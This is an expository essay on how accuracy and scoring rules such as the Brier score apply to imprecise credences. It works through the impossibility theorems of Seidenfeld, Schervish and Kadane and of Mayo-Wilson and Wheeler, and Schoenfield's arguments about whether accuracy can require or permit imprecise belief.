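# Accuracy and scoring rules for imprecise credences

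## Imprecise credences and how forecasts are scored

An imprecise credence is a state of belief that must be represented by a set of probabilities rather than a single number. For example, a forecaster has an imprecise credence if she puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 0.2 and 0.6 and has no more exact opinion. Suppose one colleague forecasts 0.2, another forecasts 0.6, and it rains. The colleague who said 0.6 was more accurate, and meteorologists have had a standard way to measure the difference since 1950. But this method scores one number at a time, so it does not directly give a score for the forecaster's interval, which contains both colleagues' numbers.

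Statisticians care about the answer because they use penalties for inaccuracy to get honest forecasts from people. Some philosophers also care, because they use the same penalties to explain why a rational person's beliefs should obey the laws of probability.

### Credal sets

A probability function assigns every proposition a number from 0 to 1, assigns 1 to whatever must be true, and assigns "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B when they can't both be true. A person's credal set, sometimes called a representor, is the set of probability functions that represents their opinion. The smallest probability that the set gives an event is the event's lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. For the forecaster above, rain has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6. Dry weather therefore has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of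 0.8, since each function in the set gives it 1 minus the probability of rain. A precise credence is the special case in which the set has only one member. The vacuous interval, [0, 1], is the opposite extreme and rules out no probability for the event.

Lower and upper probabilities can leave out much of an opinion. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine a coin found across the street from a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. The natural credal set contains just 1/4 and 3/4. The whole interval from 1/4 to 3/4 has the same lower and upper probabilities but represents a different opinion, because it includes 1/2, and nobody who knows about the factory thinks the coin might be fair.

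An imprecise credence is also different from a precise one that a person can't fully articulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that the philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on this distinction. If a person has an exact degree of belief but poor access to it, the interval is a margin of error around that number. Defenders of imprecision are interested in cases where the person has no exact degree of belief.

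### Two coins

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, sets out the standard pair of cases used to argue that imprecise credences are reasonable, or even required. In Fair Coin, all you know about the next toss is that the coin is fair. In Mystery Coin, all you know is that the objective chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95.

Everyone agrees that 0.5 is the right credence for the fair coin. A quick argument supports 0.5 in the mystery case too: your credence in heads should be an average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Since you have no reason to favour any of them, you should weight them evenly, which gives an average of 0.5.

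The philosopher James Joyce rejected this reasoning in 2005. As Schoenfield reports his view, a person who settles on 0.5 for the mystery coin acts as if there were some reason to rule out the other chances, though the evidence provides none. Joyce held that the person is "epistemically irresponsible" unless, for every number between 0.05 and 0.95, the credal set contains a function that assigns that number to heads.

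This reflects a distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Someone who has watched a hundred tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, has a lot of evidence, and it is evenly balanced. Someone who has seen no tosses of a coin of unknown bias has no evidence for either side, so the balance is also even. A single probability of 0.5 describes both people, whereas credal sets distinguish them by giving the first {0.5} and the second [0, 1]. But the width of the interval is at best a rough guide to weight, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias may leave you with a wide interval and plenty of evidence.

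A defender of precise credences can reasonably reply that the difference shows up in how people learn. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the mystery coin's possible chances starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads. If the first toss lands heads, this person's credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.635. For the fair coin, the credence stays at 0.5 however many heads come up. A precise probability function therefore reflects how much evidence a credence is based on through its conditional probabilities, which specify how belief would change.

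One difficulty for the reply is that what counts as an even spread depends on how one describes the quantity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example from climate modelling, how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls are inversely related and describe essentially the same thing, yet an even spread over one is an uneven spread over the other. The set of all probability functions is the same under either description.

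The other difficulty concerns choice. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 90 marbles: 30 red, and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If people choose what is best in expectation, no single probability function fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite. Differences in how beliefs would respond to later evidence don't justify this pattern. Whether it needs justifying is a separate question, and some experiments have found it less common than its reputation suggests.

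Joyce's case so far rests on the fit between belief and evidence, without mentioning accuracy. Schoenfield argues that an interest in accuracy cannot support his case.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist George Brier proposed a way of grading probabilistic weather forecasts. For a single event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

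A function from a forecast and an outcome to a penalty is called a scoring rule, and what makes this one useful is its effect on honesty. Consider a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. By that forecaster's own lights, the expected penalty for reporting a number x is

0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)².

A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 1. For any credence p, the expected penalty for reporting x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is smallest only when x = p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting her own credence is always the only way for a forecaster to minimize her expected penalty, as calculated from that credence.

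Many natural-looking rules lack the property. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from an honest report and 0.30 from a report of 1, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

The Brier score, which squares the forecast's error, is a convenient choice from a large family of strictly proper rules. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, define a rule for one event as a pair of functions. A forecast x receives the penalty g₁(x) if the event occurs and g₀(x) if it does not. The rule is strictly proper if, for every probability p, the expected penalty p·g₁(x) + (1 − p)·g₀(x) is smallest only when x = p.

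### Dominance

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a second use for squared penalties, one that does not depend on what the forecaster believes. Suppose that someone forecasts 0.6 for an event and 0.7 for its negation. The numbers add up to 1.3, so they break the laws of probability. Add the two Brier penalties together and compare them with those for a rival pair, 0.45 and 0.55:

| Forecasts (event, negation) | Penalty if the event occurs | Penalty if it does not |
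|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.650 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.450 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The rival pair's penalty is 0.045 lower in every outcome. One forecast strictly dominates another if its penalty is lower in every outcome, as it is here. It weakly dominates the other if its penalty is never higher and is lower in at least one outcome.

Each pair of forecasts can be plotted as a point on a plane. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the laws of probability form the straight line between them. The total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.7) to the line meets it at the rival, (0.45, 0.55). By Pythagoras' theorem, the rival is closer to both corners, and it reduces the penalty by the squared length of the perpendicular,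 0.045. Any point off the line can be improved in this way. A point on the line can't be improved for both outcomes, because moving closer to one corner means moving further from the other.

De Finetti's argument covers any finite list of events. Later work extended it from the Brier score to every continuous strictly proper rule. A rule is continuous if a small change in the forecast changes the penalty only slightly. Without continuity, the result can fail. Schervish and colleagues give an example of a discontinuous strictly proper rule under which an incoherent set of forecasts (one that violates the laws of probability) is not even weakly dominated by any coherent set.

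### From penalties to rational belief

De Finetti described a game in which a player names numbers and then pays an amount that depends on those numbers and the outcome. A player who cares about money should not name dominated numbers. But this may not bear on what the player should believe, because a person can announce one thing and believe another, and the prospect of losing money on a belief is not evidence that the belief is false.

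Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, kept de Finetti's mathematics but interpreted the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, or distance from the truth. A full belief is either right or wrong, but a degree of belief is more accurate the higher it is in a truth and the lower it is in a falsehood. Joyce's rational believer tries to minimize inaccuracy, whereas de Finetti's player tries to minimize monetary loss. If a set of credences breaks the laws of probability, another set obeys them and is closer to the truth in every possible world, so we can tell that the first set is defective without knowing the facts.

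De Finetti could pick any rule that suited his purpose, since a player who wants money will try to minimise whatever penalty the game imposes. On the new reading, Joyce had to show that the rule measures inaccuracy, because otherwise a believer has no reason to care about it. He did this in the 1998 paper by setting conditions on any reasonable measure and proving the dominance result for all measures that meet them. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), he conceded that some of the conditions were not well justified and that they were stronger than the result required. He also dropped any suggestion that believers choose their credences to keep a score down, and instead treated the score as a tool with which a third party can assess an opinion.

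This work led to accuracy-first epistemology, the view that all norms of rational belief derive from the aim of having accurate beliefs. Its arguments share a form, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). Each starts with conditions that a legitimate measure of epistemic value must meet, adds a principle from decision theory such as "do not choose a dominated option", and derives a rule about belief.

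Joyce considered imprecise credences from the start. In the 1998 paper, he calls the assumption of exact degrees of belief "absurd" as a description of real people, and in the last section he asks what the theorem means for those who lack them. He concludes only that at least one member of the set representing a person's opinion should obey the laws of probability, since otherwise every way of making the opinion exact would be less accurate than it could be. This argument scores each member separately rather than the set as a whole, so it can't determine whether [0.05, 0.95] is a better or worse opinion about the mystery coin than 0.5.

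### Choosing with a credal set

Strict propriety relies on the forecaster's being able to work out an expected penalty. With a credal set there is no single expectation to work out, because each probability in the set yields its own. Go back to the forecaster whose credence in rain is [0.2, 0.6], and suppose that the weather service insists on one number and will apply the Brier score. If the probability of rain is p, a report of x has an expected penalty of x² + p(1 − 2x). The range for each report runs between its values at the two ends of the interval:

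| Report | Expected penalty if p = 0.2 | Expected penalty if p = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

A forecaster with an imprecise credence can no longer simply minimise the expected penalty, because a report of 0.4 has a lower expected penalty than 0.5 at one end of the interval and a higher one at the other. The forecaster needs an additional decision rule, and the two that matter most for scoring are Γ-maximin and E-admissibility.

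Γ-maximin (Γ, capital gamma, is a traditional name for the set of probabilities) picks the option whose worst expected result over the credal set is best. When results are penalties, this is the option whose highest expected penalty is lowest. Here the rule selects 0.5, for which the expected penalty is 0.25 under every probability in the set. The worst-case expected penalty for 0.4, the midpoint of the interval, is 0.28, even though the midpoint seems the natural summary of the forecaster's opinion. Γ-maximin also yields the common choices about Ellsberg's urn. It selects a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3, over a bet on blue, whose probability of winning could be 0. It also selects a bet on "not red", which wins with probability 2/3, over a bet on "not blue", whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/3.

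E-admissibility is more permissive. It allows any option that is best in expectation for at least one probability in the credal set. Since the Brier score is strictly proper, a report is best in expectation only for the probability equal to it. The rule therefore allows every report from 0.2 to 0.6 and forbids all others, leaving the forecaster to choose within that range.

For this forecaster the two rules are compatible, because 0.5 lies in the interval. For the coin from the trick factory they conflict. Γ-maximin again recommends 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25 under either hypothesis. E-admissibility allows only 1/4 and 3/4, and forbids 0.5 because it is not the best report under either hypothesis. Which verdict is right depends on whether one thinks it more important to be safe or to act on a probability that one takes seriously, and the credal set does not settle that. *Truthful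 Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that forecasters cannot resolve such indecision alone without giving up the uncertainty that caused it, so whoever will act on the forecast should tell them how to resolve it.

Under Γ-maximin, the weather service also learns very little about a forecaster's opinion from the single number reported. Forecasters with the interval [0.2, 0.6], with [0.05, 0.95] for the mystery coin, or with the vacuous interval all report 0.5, as does anyone who knows that a coin is fair. To tell them apart, the service would have to let them report their intervals and find a penalty that makes the honest interval the best one to report. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule can be strictly proper in this way.

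## The proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise forecasts

Proposition 5 of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012) is an impossibility result about forecasts of a single event, such as rain. The forecaster reports an interval [a, b], and a single number x counts as the interval [x, x]. No scoring rule for such reports is strictly proper if its penalties are real numbers that vary continuously with the endpoints. The proof also assumes that forecasters with a precise credence minimise their expected penalty, and that anyone choosing between two forecasts may pick the one whose penalty is never higher. The second assumption is a weak admissibility principle, since it permits the choice without requiring it.

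Short statements of the theorem tend to omit some of this. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say in their abstract that there is no strictly proper scoring rule for imprecise probabilities, but Seidenfeld and colleagues construct one, in the paper that proves the theorem, by giving up real-valued penalties. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, writes that any continuous real-valued rule leaves some interval forecasts weakly dominated. This is slightly too strong, because a rule that scores each interval by its midpoint leaves 0.5 and [0, 1] exactly tied, so neither dominates the other. A tie is still enough to defeat strict propriety. The 2011 statement puts "strictly" in brackets, which suggests that even merely proper rules, under which honesty is one of the best reports, are impossible. But a rule that gives every forecast a penalty of 7, whatever the weather, is proper, since no report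 scores better than the honest one.

### The dimension argument

The 2011 proof starts from a general formula for penalties on point forecasts and includes the claim that a suitable pair of rival intervals must exist. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's proof makes it easier to see why.

Suppose two different intervals, A and B, have the same penalty if it stays dry. If it rains, one of them, say A, has a penalty no higher than the other's. Then A does at least as well as B whatever the weather, so a forecaster whose credence is B may report A instead. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every interval a different dry-weather penalty.

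It is easy to give every precise forecast a different penalty. If the forecast probability of rain is x and the day is dry, the Brier score's penalty is x², which is different for every x from 0 to 1. But an interval has two endpoints that can vary separately. If we plot the lower endpoint on one axis and the upper endpoint on the other, the intervals fill a triangle, and the precise credences form one of its edges. The penalty has to map every point in this two-dimensional region to a different point on a line.

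No continuous function can give every interval a different dry-weather penalty. If three intervals X, Y and Z have different penalties, with Y's between the other two, we can draw a path through the triangle from X to Z that avoids Y. The penalty changes continuously along the path from X's value to Z's, so at some point it must equal Y's. Since the path avoids Y, that point is a different interval with the same penalty. The argument fails for precise credences because, for example, any continuous path from 0.2 to 0.6 must pass through 0.4.

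### Two penalties that fail

Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two natural candidates. One applies the Brier score to whichever endpoint is more favourable, so a forecast of [a, b] for rain receives a penalty of (1 − b)² if it rains and a² if it stays dry. This rule is useless on its own because [0, 1] always receives a penalty of zero, so they add the width of the interval to the penalty. Whether or not it rains, the forecast [0.25, 0.75] then receives 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16, while the point forecast 0.5 receives 1/4. A forecaster whose credence is [0.25, 0.75] therefore gets a lower penalty by misreporting it as 0.5.

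Reducing the penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty is a quarter of the width, [0.25, 0.75] gets a total penalty of 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16, while 0.5 and [0, 1] each get 1/4. The interval [0.25, 0.75] now dominates both, so someone with a precise credence of 0.5 has a reason to report an imprecise one.

The other candidate has one score for each endpoint:

| | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
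|---|---|---|
| Lower Brier score, for lower endpoint a | (1 − a)² | 1 + a² |
| Upper Brier score, for upper endpoint b | (1 − b)² + 1 | b² |

If the service adds the two scores, the forecast [0, 1] receives a penalty of 2 whatever the weather, while the point forecast 0.5 receives only 1.5. The vague forecaster therefore again does better by reporting a precise forecast.

These examples all use intervals centred on 0.5, where the problem is easiest to see. Most people would want a rule to treat a forecast of [0.2, 0.6] for rain the same as a forecast of [0.4, 0.8] for dry weather, since they express the same opinion. Under any rule with this symmetry, an interval centred on 0.5 gets the same penalty whether or not it rains. Of any two such intervals, one therefore does at least as well as the other in both cases, so the rule isn't strictly proper. This argument doesn't assume continuity.

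### A score in two tiers

Seidenfeld and colleagues also prove a positive result, Proposition 6, using a lexicographic score that compares forecasts by their lower Brier scores and uses their upper Brier scores only to break ties. They prove that this score is strictly proper for a forecaster who follows Γ-maximin, and also for one who uses Γ-maximin to choose among the E-admissible forecasts.

Take the forecaster with the credence [0.2, 0.6] and suppose that she follows Γ-maximin. If the probability of rain is p, the expected lower Brier score for a lower endpoint a is 1 − 2pa + a². The extra 1 in the dry-weather penalty ensures that dry weather is never the better outcome, so her worst case is always the lowest probability of rain in her credal set, 0.2. There the expected penalty is

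1 − 0.4a + a² = 0.96 + (a − 0.2)²,

which is smallest only at a = 0.2. In the upper Brier score the extra 1 is in the penalty for rain, so her worst case is the highest probability of rain, 0.6. The expected penalty for an upper endpoint b is then

b² + 1.2(1 − b) = 0.84 + (b − 0.6)²,

which is smallest only at b = 0.6.

| Number reported | Worst case as lower endpoint | Worst case as upper endpoint |
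|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

The lower tier determines her lower endpoint but not her upper one, because b does not appear in that tier. The upper tier then singles out [0.2, 0.6] among the intervals that start at 0.2.

This no longer holds when the tiers are added, because the worst case for a sum has to use the same probability of rain in both parts. The expected total is 1 + a² + b² + 2p(1 − a − b). Her honest report has a worst case of 1.64, at p = 0.6. Reporting 0.5 for both endpoints gives an expected total of exactly 1.5 whatever p is, and no other report has a worst case that low. She therefore reports 0.5, as she would under the ordinary Brier score.

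The two-tier score recovers only the endpoints, so it cannot distinguish the trick-factory credence {1/4, 3/4} from the whole interval [1/4, 3/4]. It also depends on the forecaster using Γ-maximin. Under E-admissibility alone, the lower tier would allow our forecaster to report any lower endpoint from 0.2 to 0.6.

The service has a bigger difficulty when it compares forecasters. Suppose that one reports exactly 0.3, another reports [0.29, 0.9], and it rains. The first wins on the lower tier, by 0.49 to 0.5041, so the second forecaster's much better upper endpoint is ignored. If the service had put the upper tier first, the second forecaster would have won, by 1.01 to 1.49. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that the order of the tiers is irrelevant. This is true of the incentive to be honest, but the order can change how forecasters rank.

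Later authors have found other ways around the theorem. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) recover a credal set from all the point forecasts that its holder finds admissible. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* uses a randomised score.

### From forecasts to beliefs

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler turn the theorem from a result about reports into one about beliefs. Instead of asking what a forecaster should announce, they ask which belief states a person can regard as rational on grounds of accuracy alone. Their Theorem 3.1 is that six premises cannot all be true:

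| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | A belief state about a proposition is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Quantifiability | A real number measures how inaccurate a belief state is |
| Extensionality | Inaccuracy depends only on the belief state and on whether the proposition is true |
| Continuity | Similar intervals are similarly inaccurate |
| Admissibility | If a person regards one belief state as rational, they also regard as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth |
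| Strict immodesty | A rational person regards only their own belief state as rational |

The proof repeats the dimension argument, with inaccuracy in place of the penalty. Joyce accepts strict immodesty but rejects the separate view that a body of evidence permits only one credence. On his view, two people with the same evidence may both be rational, even though each, judging by accuracy, must regard the other's credence as a mistake.

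The new version covers more cases than Proposition 5. Seidenfeld and colleagues assumed that people with precise credences minimise expected penalties, whereas Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler need only the admissibility premise, so doubts about expected utility don't undermine their result. The result still holds if penalties can be infinite, because adding infinity to the end of a line leaves it one-dimensional. It also holds if we allow belief states that are not intervals, like {1/4, 3/4}, because the intervals that cause the problem are still included.

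The theorem also applies to some rival models of uncertainty. A Dempster-Shafer function divides one unit of belief among sets of possibilities and can leave part of it uncommitted. A person might put 0.2 on rain, 0.4 on dry weather and the remaining 0.4 on "one or the other". Two of these numbers can vary freely, as with the endpoints of an interval, so the same proof works.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that the result extends to any finite number of propositions, by a deeper theorem that no continuous function maps a region one-to-one into a space of lower dimension. This argument works for credal sets over every combination of truth values, but it is less clear that it works for a separate interval for each proposition. Three logically independent events have six endpoints but eight possible combinations of outcomes, each with its own penalty, so counting dimensions does not rule out a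 strictly immodest measure.

A defender of imprecise credences should give up continuity, quantifiability or strict immodesty, because extensionality and admissibility are central to accuracy-first epistemology and imprecision is the view at issue.

### Dropping continuity

Continuity looks like a mathematical convenience, and there might be good reasons for a measure of inaccuracy to jump. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler suggest that it might jump when an interval shrinks to a precise credence, since precision can reflect much stronger evidence. It might also jump when someone gives probability zero to a truth.

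The dimension argument applies inside any patch of the triangle, however small, so a strictly immodest measure must be discontinuous somewhere in every patch. Its discontinuities therefore form a dense set. Wheeler (2015), in *Philosophical Foundations of Imprecise Probability*, concludes that we should keep the continuity requirement.

An artificial example shows how badly a scoring rule can behave without continuity. The rule interleaves the decimal digits of an interval's two endpoints, so that [0.25, 0.75] becomes 0.2755, and gives the result a Brier score. (It treats 1 as 0.999… to avoid ambiguity.) Different intervals yield different numbers, and a lower number is better in dry weather and worse in rain, so no interval does at least as well as another in both. The other five premises are therefore consistent without continuity. But [0.2, 0.6] becomes 0.26 and [0.1999, 0.6] becomes about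 0.169, so a change of 0.0001 in one endpoint cuts the dry-weather penalty from 0.068 to 0.029. Someone with a precise credence of 0.5, scored as 0.55, could also lower their expected penalty by reporting [0.49, 0.99], scored as 0.4999. The rule satisfies the five premises only because they don't require anyone to minimise expected penalties.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say the discontinuity holds "almost everywhere", but their proof does not show this in the usual mathematical sense. The interleaved score jumps only at intervals with an endpoint whose decimal expansion terminates, and these intervals have zero total area in the triangle. They are dense, however, so the score is still of little practical use. Even a discontinuous strictly proper score would also have to treat rain and dry weather asymmetrically, because the argument from centred intervals does not rely on continuity.

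### Dropping numerical scores

Joyce would give up quantifiability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that, in conversation, he held that a single number can measure inaccuracy only when a single probability function represents the belief. Their suggested rationale is that if a credence is indeterminate, its distance from the truth may be too. The credence [1/3, 2/3] in a true proposition would then have every Brier penalty from 1/9 to 4/9. Wheeler says the lexicographic score also gives up quantifiability, since it replaces the single number with something richer.

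The drawback is that many credences can no longer be compared for accuracy. For example, a precise credence of 0.5 in the same true proposition has a penalty of 1/4, which lies inside the range of penalties for [1/3, 2/3]. Without a further rule for comparing sets of penalties, we can't tell whether 0.5 is more accurate than the interval, less accurate, or equally accurate.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler raise a different objection. Someone may have accurate beliefs about Seattle's climate and inaccurate ones about German geography. To sum up their accuracy in one number, we have to decide how much each subject matters, which Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say depends on a person's interests and values. If indeterminacy is a reason to give up numerical measures of accuracy for imprecise credences, it is also a reason to give them up for precise credences in several propositions.

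That would undermine the dominance arguments for the laws of probability. De Finetti's incoherent forecaster, with 0.6 for an event and 0.7 for its negation, does worse than the rival pair only in total penalty. If the event occurs, the rival does worse on the event itself and better on the negation. Unless we can add the two penalties, we cannot say that the rival is more accurate. Joyce could reply that the two cases differ, because each precise credence has a definite distance from the truth and only the weighting is in doubt. He would then need to defend the weighting without appealing to anyone's interests.

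### From strict to mild immodesty

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would keep numerical scores and replace strict immodesty with mild immodesty. Under mild immodesty, a rational person must regard their own credence as rational on grounds of accuracy, but may regard other credences as rational on the same grounds.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler begin with Joyce's own argument that if your credences imply that another set is more accurate, you seem to be in the position of someone who says "it's raining, but I don't believe it". They accept for the sake of argument that this would be irrational. But it shows only that you shouldn't regard your credences as worse than the alternatives; others might be equally good. The demand for a unique best answer came from experimenters, who need it to get honest reports, and that need doesn't arise when you're deciding what to believe.

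They also appeal to evidence. A historian knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops, while Bill believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Bill's belief is as accurate as the historian's but has much weaker grounds. If the width of a credal set reflects the quality of the evidence, as Joyce holds, states of different widths may be equally accurate, and accuracy alone won't single one out.

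Even a rule that gives every report a score of 7 is mildly immodest, so Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add conditions to exclude such rules. They prove that every remaining measure scores an imprecise credence as if it were a single probability within its bounds. The simplest example is the midpoint rule. Whether the midpoint rule is mildly immodest depends on how people choose between reports. Under E-admissibility, someone with the credence [0.2, 0.6] accepts any report with a midpoint from 0.2 to 0.6, including their own credence. Under Γ-maximin, they accept only reports with a midpoint of 0.5. They must then reject their own credence, whose midpoint is 0.4, so the rule violates even mild immodesty.

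The weather service loses most from this proposal. Under the midpoint rule, a forecaster who is completely ignorant about rain can report 0.5 without penalty, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler concede that such a measure is useless to an experimenter. If ignorant and well-informed forecasters both report 0.5, the service loses the information it asked for. Konek is less worried about dishonest reports. Researchers need continuous, differentiable real-valued penalties to train neural networks that produce imprecise classifications, and Konek argues that some strategic forecasting is harmless or even useful. An overly cautious expert may hold an interval too wide to guide any decision, and a rule that encourages the expert to report a narrower one could extract useful information. But the service would have to know how its rule changes people's reports and want that change.

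## Whether accuracy can require or permit imprecise credences

Mild immodesty allows a person with an imprecise credence to regard it as rational. But Joyce thinks rationality requires the credence [0.05, 0.95] for the mystery coin, whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. He also thinks rules of evidence matter only because they help us have accurate beliefs. In a manuscript that Schoenfield quotes, Joyce writes that they "have no independent normative status". If he is right on both counts, [0.05, 0.95] should serve accuracy in some way that 0.5 does not, but Schoenfield argues that it doesn't.

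### A precise credence that does as well

Schoenfield's first premise, Permission, is that rationality can't require a belief state if, on every acceptable measure of inaccuracy, some alternative is at least as accurate whatever the truth. This is because someone who cares only about accuracy could reasonably ask why they shouldn't adopt the alternative.

The other three premises restrict the measures. Extension requires a measure for imprecise credences to agree with some plausible continuous measure on precise ones. Under Boundedness, penalties run from 0, for certainty in the truth, to 1, for certainty in a falsehood. Under Probabilistic Admissibility, nothing even weakly dominates a belief state made up of probability functions. Schoenfield addresses this last premise to people like Joyce, who think that, for any set of chances, someone could know only that a coin's chance is in the set,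 and would then have to adopt the set as their credence. If another state dominated that one, the evidence would require people to be needlessly inaccurate.

Now suppose that [0.05, 0.95] receives a penalty of 0.36 if the coin lands heads. As a precise credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its Brier penalty if the coin lands heads falls continuously from 1 to 0, so some precise credence also receives 0.36. That credence is 0.4, since (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the coin lands tails, a credence of 0.4 receives a penalty of 0.16. The interval must also receive 0.16, because with a lower penalty it would weakly dominate 0.4, and with a higher one 0.4 would weakly dominate it. The precise credence therefore does exactly as well as the interval in both cases, so by Permission, rationality can't require the interval.

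The same reasoning works for any other penalty and any other imprecise credence about the coin. It doesn't assume that the measure is strictly proper, and it needs continuity only among precise credences. It doesn't apply to the artificial score that interleaves the digits of an interval's endpoints, because that score is discontinuous even among precise credences. It treats 0.5 as 0.55 but 0.4999 as 0.44999999.

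### Scores that are not numbers

Joyce would give up numerical scores for imprecise credences, so Schoenfield's second proof allows the score to be any kind of object, such as a set of numbers. It still assumes Probabilistic Admissibility and adds Strong Extensionality, the principle that the score depends only on how much credence a person gives to each proposition and on which propositions are true.

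The proof relies on the same symmetry as the earlier argument about intervals centred on 0.5. Someone with the credence [0.05, 0.95] in heads has the same credence in tails, so their score is the same however the coin lands. The same is true of someone who gives 0.5 to each. If the interval were more accurate than 0.5 for one outcome, it would be more accurate for both, and so would dominate 0.5. It is therefore never more accurate. The proof covers only intervals centred on 0.5, but those include the one Joyce recommends.

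Berger and Das (2020), in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, add a premise, Completeness, that any two belief states are comparable in accuracy. This lets them draw the stronger conclusion that the interval and 0.5 are equally accurate. Schoenfield's proof doesn't need Completeness, because if two states are incomparable, neither is more accurate than the other. But without it, Permission has to cover incomparable alternatives as well as equally good ones. Schoenfield defends this by pointing out that the interval still has no advantage in any outcome. That seems right if states can only be compared outcome by outcome, but it is less clear if a person may also care about, say, the best and worst penalties in a set.

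The two-tier score of Seidenfeld and colleagues is not a counterexample, even though it makes an honest interval the best report for a forecaster who follows Γ-maximin, because it must violate one of the two premises. If we score only the credence in heads, 0.5 receives the pair (0.25, 1.25) for heads and (1.25, 0.25) for tails, so Strong Extensionality fails, as Berger and Das point out. If we score heads and tails together and add up each tier, the score is symmetric again, but 0.5 has a first-tier total of 1.5 and [0.25, 0.75] has 1.625, however the coin lands, so the precise credence dominates.

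### The case against permission

None of this shows that imprecise credences are irrational, since two belief states that do equally well might both be permissible. Schoenfield's argument against permitting imprecise credences starts from the Principal Principle, under which your credence in an event should equal its chance if you know that chance and nothing else relevant. For example, if you know that a coin is fair, your credence in heads should be 0.5.

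Reversing the second proof shows that 0.5 is never more accurate than [0.05, 0.95]. So by Permission, rationality can't require 0.5, even for a coin that you know is fair. An accuracy-first epistemologist who wants to keep the Principal Principle has to give up a premise, and Schoenfield thinks it should be Probabilistic Admissibility for imprecise credences. Someone who believes that imprecise credences are always irrational has no reason to accept that premise, and would welcome the result that 0.5 dominates the interval. Those who think that every imprecise credence is permitted by some body of evidence do need it.

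Berger and Das suspect that the Principal Principle can be rescued. If you hold [0.05, 0.95] about a coin that you know is fair, nearly every function in your credal set violates the principle. There may be accuracy-based arguments against holding any of those functions as a precise credence, and perhaps a set that contains them is defective for the same reason. But this reasoning judges a set by its members, whereas Permission depends only on the accuracy of the set itself.

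Schoenfield doesn't conclude that everyone needs precise credences. It would be odd to require a credence of exactly 0.63451 that a candidate will win an election, but the interval [0.3423, 0.8746] is no less arbitrary and has two equally exact endpoints. Another possibility is that a person's credence is sometimes indeterminate. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield explain in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that Rinard and Levinstein interpret imprecise credences this way. On this interpretation, the person has some precise credence, but there is no fact about which one.

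### Evidence instead of accuracy

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree with Schoenfield that accuracy gives nobody a reason to prefer an imprecise credence. Their Theorem 4.1 builds on her result and says that an imprecise credence must score like a single number within its bounds. Schoenfield's premises alone would allow [0.6, 0.8] to score like 0.1.

The additional conditions are modest. If every number in one credence is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first credence gets the lower penalty. Adding numbers to a credence can't lower its penalty if they are all further from the truth than the existing ones, and can't raise it if they are all closer. So the penalty for [0.2, 0.6] always lies between the penalties for 0.2 and 0.6. By continuity, some number in the interval gets the same penalty as the interval if the coin lands heads, and some possibly different number does if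 it lands tails.

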